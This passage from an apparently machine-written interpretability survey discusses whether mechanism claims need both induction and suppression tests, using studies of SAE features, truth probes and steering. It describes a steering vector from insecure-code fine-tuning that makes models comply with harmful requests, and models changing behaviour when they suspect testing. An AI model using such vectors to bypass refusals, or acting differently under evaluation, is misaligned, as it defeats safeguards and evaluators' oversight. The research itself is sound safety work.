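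Heimersheim and Nanda's advice is more flexible. They suggest choosing the direction of patching based on the question being asked. This fits the narrower requirement well, because a claim to have found the mechanism involves two questions, namely what the behavior depends on and what is enough to restore it.

### How precise each result is

Any requirement also needs a way to express uncertainty. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that papers usually report a single number, even when the researchers watched the results come in or steered the evaluation toward suspected failures. The proposal begins by defining what the number estimates:

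θ = E[s(x, i)], with x drawn from P and i drawn from Q

Here P is the distribution of prompts, Q is the distribution of interventions, and s is a score with fixed limits, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Stating Q matters because the choice of replacement value can change the answer, as it did in Oskin's experiments.

Asiaee then gives confidence intervals for θ, including a kind that stays valid no matter how often the researcher checks the data or when the experiment stops. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times less evaluation than a simpler one. On circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the method also showed that some apparent differences between techniques had no statistical support.

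A standard textbook bound gives an idea of the precision that a two-way requirement would need. For n independent prompts chosen in advance and scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 prompts and δ = 0.05, that is about 14 percentage points either way. To be 95% confident about induction and suppression at once, a researcher can use δ = 0.025 for each, which widens the margin to about 15 points. Showing that an intervention works on at least 70% of prompts in both directions would then take an observed success rate of about 85% in each. More exact methods for yes-or-no scores need somewhat less, but many of the tests on refusal and personas used 100 prompts or fewer.

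Narrow confidence intervals do not prevent misinterpretation. A researcher could measure the effect of a dormant pathway precisely and still be wrong about what the model normally does.

### Whether understanding the mechanism matters

Neel Nanda and colleagues took a pragmatic position in 2025 that makes much of this debate less important. As Joshi and colleagues summarize it, researchers should choose a proxy task where success would mean progress toward their ultimate goal, then judge their methods by results on that task. By this standard, a team that wants to stop a model from blackmailing people needs a suppression method that works in new situations, but doesn't need to show that the same vector can also cause blackmail.

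Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on SAE features, which failed when the data changed. A defender of the pragmatic view could answer that a proxy task with more varied data would have exposed the failure without any theory of the model's internals.

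The disagreement is partly empirical. If components that pass in both directions also generalize better to new kinds of prompts, even a pragmatist has reason to run the second test. Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Lin and Liu tested this. A researcher could score many steering vectors for induction and suppression on one set of prompts, measure their effects on a very different set, and check whether the two scores together predict those effects better than either score alone. If they do not, the case for requiring both directions rests on what the word "mechanism" implies, and people who only want to control a model can reasonably ignore it.

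## What a one-directional result can support

Many interpretability papers test only one direction, but their results still support some claims. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic rule that ablation suggests a feature is necessary on the prompts tested, while steering suggests it is sufficient in the context tested. The table below extends this rule to five claims, assuming that the tests succeeded, the researchers ran matched controls, and the model still wrote coherent text.

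| Claim about the component | Induction only | Suppression only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable as a control | Yes, for producing the behavior | Yes, for removing it | Yes, in both directions |
| Takes part in the behavior when nobody intervenes | Weak evidence, since the push may act by a route the model never uses | Good evidence, if the ablation writes in realistic values | Stronger evidence, unless both tests share a flaw |
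| Needed on these inputs | No | Yes, on the prompts where ablation removed the behavior | Same as suppression only |
| Enough on these inputs | Yes, given everything else the model computes on them | No | Same as induction only |
| The main mechanism | No | No | A reasonable candidate that other tests could rule out |

Intervening in a second direction adds nothing to the claim that a component is needed for a behavior, or to the claim that it is enough to produce the behavior, because each claim depends on one kind of experiment. The second direction helps most with the claim that the component takes part in the behavior.

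A claim that a model needs something also has to specify whether it needs a particular direction or the information that direction carries. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied models that track a running quantity, such as how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang ablated a probe's direction, a newly trained probe could read the quantity as well as before. One bracket-tracking model still lost close to a third of its accuracy, so it relied on that direction even though the information was available elsewhere. In other cases, ablating one direction had almost no effect. Jiang then removed directions until no linear probe could read the quantity. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy as a result, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by under 3%.

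Repairing an ablation is not an induction test, because it starts from a prompt on which the model already shows the behavior. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5 7B. Ablating a few attention heads damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head matters for the task, but there is no sign that it carries the instruction to add.

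Another problem is that claims about the main mechanism can depend on how the researcher analyzes the data. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares about 7,600 defensible analyses of one model's behavior on one task. Roughly 48% attribute the behavior to early layers and 44% to late ones.

### Nine features for looking up a label

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a well-controlled suppression result. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words, so that "produce" and "smell" together might mean "find". The query contains one of these pairs among unrelated words, and the model has to give that pair's label.

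The researchers looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that were active at the last token of nearly every such prompt. With one type of SAE, they found nine. Accuracy started at 100% because they kept only prompts that the model had answered correctly. Ablating all nine features at that token lowered it to 18.4%. They also ablated 20 control sets of nine features that were active about as often and as strongly, and accuracy averaged 93.6%.

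The researchers chose the features by their activity alone, so the selection didn't guarantee that ablating them would affect accuracy. Across four tasks and three types of SAE, ablating the chosen features always lowered accuracy more than the average control did. Where the effect was smallest, accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

The strongest conclusion is that most of Gemma 2 2B's correct answers on this task depend on the set of nine features at the last token. Hoang and colleagues caution that not every feature in a set may be necessary. The features are also not specific to this task. The same SAE gave five features for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and the reported overlap implies that four of them are among the nine.

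An induction test would be hard to design here because the correct label changes from prompt to prompt, and none of the nine features pushed the output in a consistent direction when ablated. Adding the features to an unrelated prompt could not produce the right label, because such a prompt has none. A researcher could restore the features in a run where the word pairs had been scrambled, but the scrambling would also remove other information the task requires, so a failure would be weak evidence about the features.

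### Features that a probe and the model share

*Decodability is Not Causality* tests suppression on true-or-false questions. The researchers told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively, then ranked SAE features once by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Features near the top of both rankings formed the shared set.

Ablating 16 shared features changed the answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model always answered "True" or "False", so incoherent text cannot explain the difference. The size of the disturbance cannot explain it either. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length and the 16 shared features made up 5.7%, yet ablating the shared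 features changed about twice as many answers.

The direction of the changes is harder to interpret because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements and "False" to only 90. Ablation changed 86 of the "True" answers (12%) and 4 of the "False" ones (4%), so it does seem to favor "False", though much less strongly than the raw counts suggest.

These results support the claim that Gemma 2 9B's answers to some of these statements depend on the shared features. They do not show that the features produce deception. The ablation lowered accuracy under the deceptive instruction from 40% to 33%, so it did not make the model more honest. To test induction, a researcher could raise the shared features on statements that the model labels false and see whether its answer changes to "True".

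### A vector that brings out harmful replies

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested the other direction. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code and ran each one and its original on the same prompts. The average difference in activations gave a steering vector, which they added to the original model at a few middle layers. The table shows how often each version gave coherent, harmful replies to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark:

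| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

On a second benchmark, steering produced harmful replies to between 15% and 62% of requests.

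As a control, the researchers computed a vector in the same way from secure code and added it to Qwen3.5 27B. The model gave no harmful replies on either benchmark, and nearly all its replies were coherent. So the procedure does not cause harm with every set of training data. However, the researchers did not rescale the two vectors to the same length, and a shorter vector would have less effect.

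The table also gives a reason not to assume that the vector reproduces what fine-tuning did. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning produced almost no harmful replies on StrongREJECT, but the vector produced many. At least at that strength, the vector must do something in those two models that fine-tuning did not.

What to call the behavior is also debatable. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, not the ordinary questions that first revealed emergent misalignment, so a harmful reply mainly shows that the model did not refuse. If the behavior is refusal, the experiment suppresses it.

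The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title makes, namely that adding the insecure-code vector makes these six models comply with many harmful requests they otherwise almost always refuse. A suppression test would subtract or ablate the vector in the fine-tuned models. It would be informative for the four Qwen models, but the fine-tuned Llama's compliance rate is only 0.6%, so there is almost nothing to suppress on this benchmark.

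The results at different strengths show how such a test could mislead. With the vector added to the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5 27B, the rate of coherent harmful replies was 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and 0% at a strength of 5. Only 4 of the model's 313 replies at the higher strength were coherent, so the drop to 0% did not mean the model had become safe again.

### Untested, failed and invalid

If a paper reports only induction, its readers do not know whether suppression would have worked. This is different from knowing that suppression failed, as an example with invented numbers shows.

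Suppose a researcher gives a component a 30% chance of mediating a behavior, meaning that the model normally produces the behavior through it. An induction test succeeds 80% of the time if the component does mediate the behavior and 30% of the time if it does not. After a success, the probability is

(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 53%

A suppression test then succeeds 70% of the time if the component mediates the behavior and 30% of the time if it does not. We assume that the two tests succeed or fail independently in each case.

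| Suppression test | Probability that the component mediates the behavior |
|---|---|
| Not run | 53% |
| Passed | 73% |
| Failed | 33% |
| Failed, but redundancy lowers the 70% to 40% | 49% |

A failure brings the probability back close to the initial 30%. If the model probably has backup components, though, the result matters less, because real mediators pass the test 40% of the time and others pass it 30% of the time. A failure then barely changes the probability, and a pass raises it only to 60%.

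The 53% figure also holds only if the test's absence has nothing to do with its likely result. For readers who suspect that the researchers ran the test and left out a failure, a figure between 33% and 53% is more reasonable.

Besides the direct evidence of self-repair, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives some support for lowering the 70%. It found that ablating attention patterns reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.6% on familiar kinds of input, but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on the others.

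Researchers can also measure how sensitive a test is, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does for SAE features in two small Pythia models. Each feature's label was the next token most strongly associated with its activity. Ablation specifically harmed predictions of that token for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of equally active features with other labels. Activating a feature where it was normally inactive supported the label for 65% of features, and at least one of the two tests supported it for 70%. So about 40% passed both tests, 25% only the activation test, and 5% only the ablation test.

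To find out how often ablation misses a real effect, the researchers also ablated directions they had built to influence a chosen token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of them. If that 90% and the 0.5% from the controls replace the 70% and 30% in the example, a failed suppression test lowers the probability from 53% to 10%. The 10% is probably too low for SAE features, which often share their role with other features. In the larger model, the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

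Even a sensitive test can fail for reasons unrelated to the component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that neither a positive nor a null result from ablating a head is sufficient evidence by itself. Researchers need to check what their code actually sets to zero, use a continuous score that has room to rise or fall, and compare the result with matched controls on data they did not use to choose the head.

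Quirke applies a similar rule to failed steering. In Qwen, adding a direction that separates addition from subtraction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts. The test had passed checks set in advance, including one that the intervention was strong enough to affect the output, so Quirke counts this as a negative result and concludes that the true success rate is probably below 11%. The same experiment in Llama broke down before the researcher could add the direction, so Quirke counts it as no evidence either way. An invalid test like this would leave the probability in the example above at 53%.

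In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) recommends reporting a failed test as "not established" for the specific intervention, site, strength and outcome measured. A paper could say, for example, that ablating a vector at layer 12 did not reduce refusal on 100 harmful requests. This result would not show that the vector plays no role in refusal, because the model might use the same information at another layer or in a form that the ablation did not remove.

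### Uses that need only one direction

Some practical questions concern only one direction, even if a claim to have found a mechanism should require both. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a component can be turned off needs only a suppression test that includes new prompts and checks the model's other abilities.

Safety testing is another example. Models sometimes remark in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and this awareness may change how they behave. Evaluators can try to suppress it to see what the model does without it, and they don't need to induce it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns, however, that an overall suppression rate is an unreliable target, because these remarks take several forms that affect behavior differently. A lower rate could reflect the loss of a form that had little effect.

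Someone looking for security weaknesses may need only induction. Cao and colleagues show that people who can edit a model's activations can use a vector to make it comply with harmful requests. This is a risk whether or not the model uses that vector without intervention.

An engineer who wants to delete attention heads to reduce a model's compute also needs only a suppression test, but hopes to see no effect. Backups that take over for the deleted heads are welcome, as long as they keep working. They may fail on unfamiliar inputs, so the engineer should include some in the test.

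Uses of the same kind also differ in how strong the evidence must be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions for a concept, while editing a single fact requires separating that fact from everything stored near it. A vector that also affects related concepts might be good enough for changing a model's tone but useless for correcting one date.
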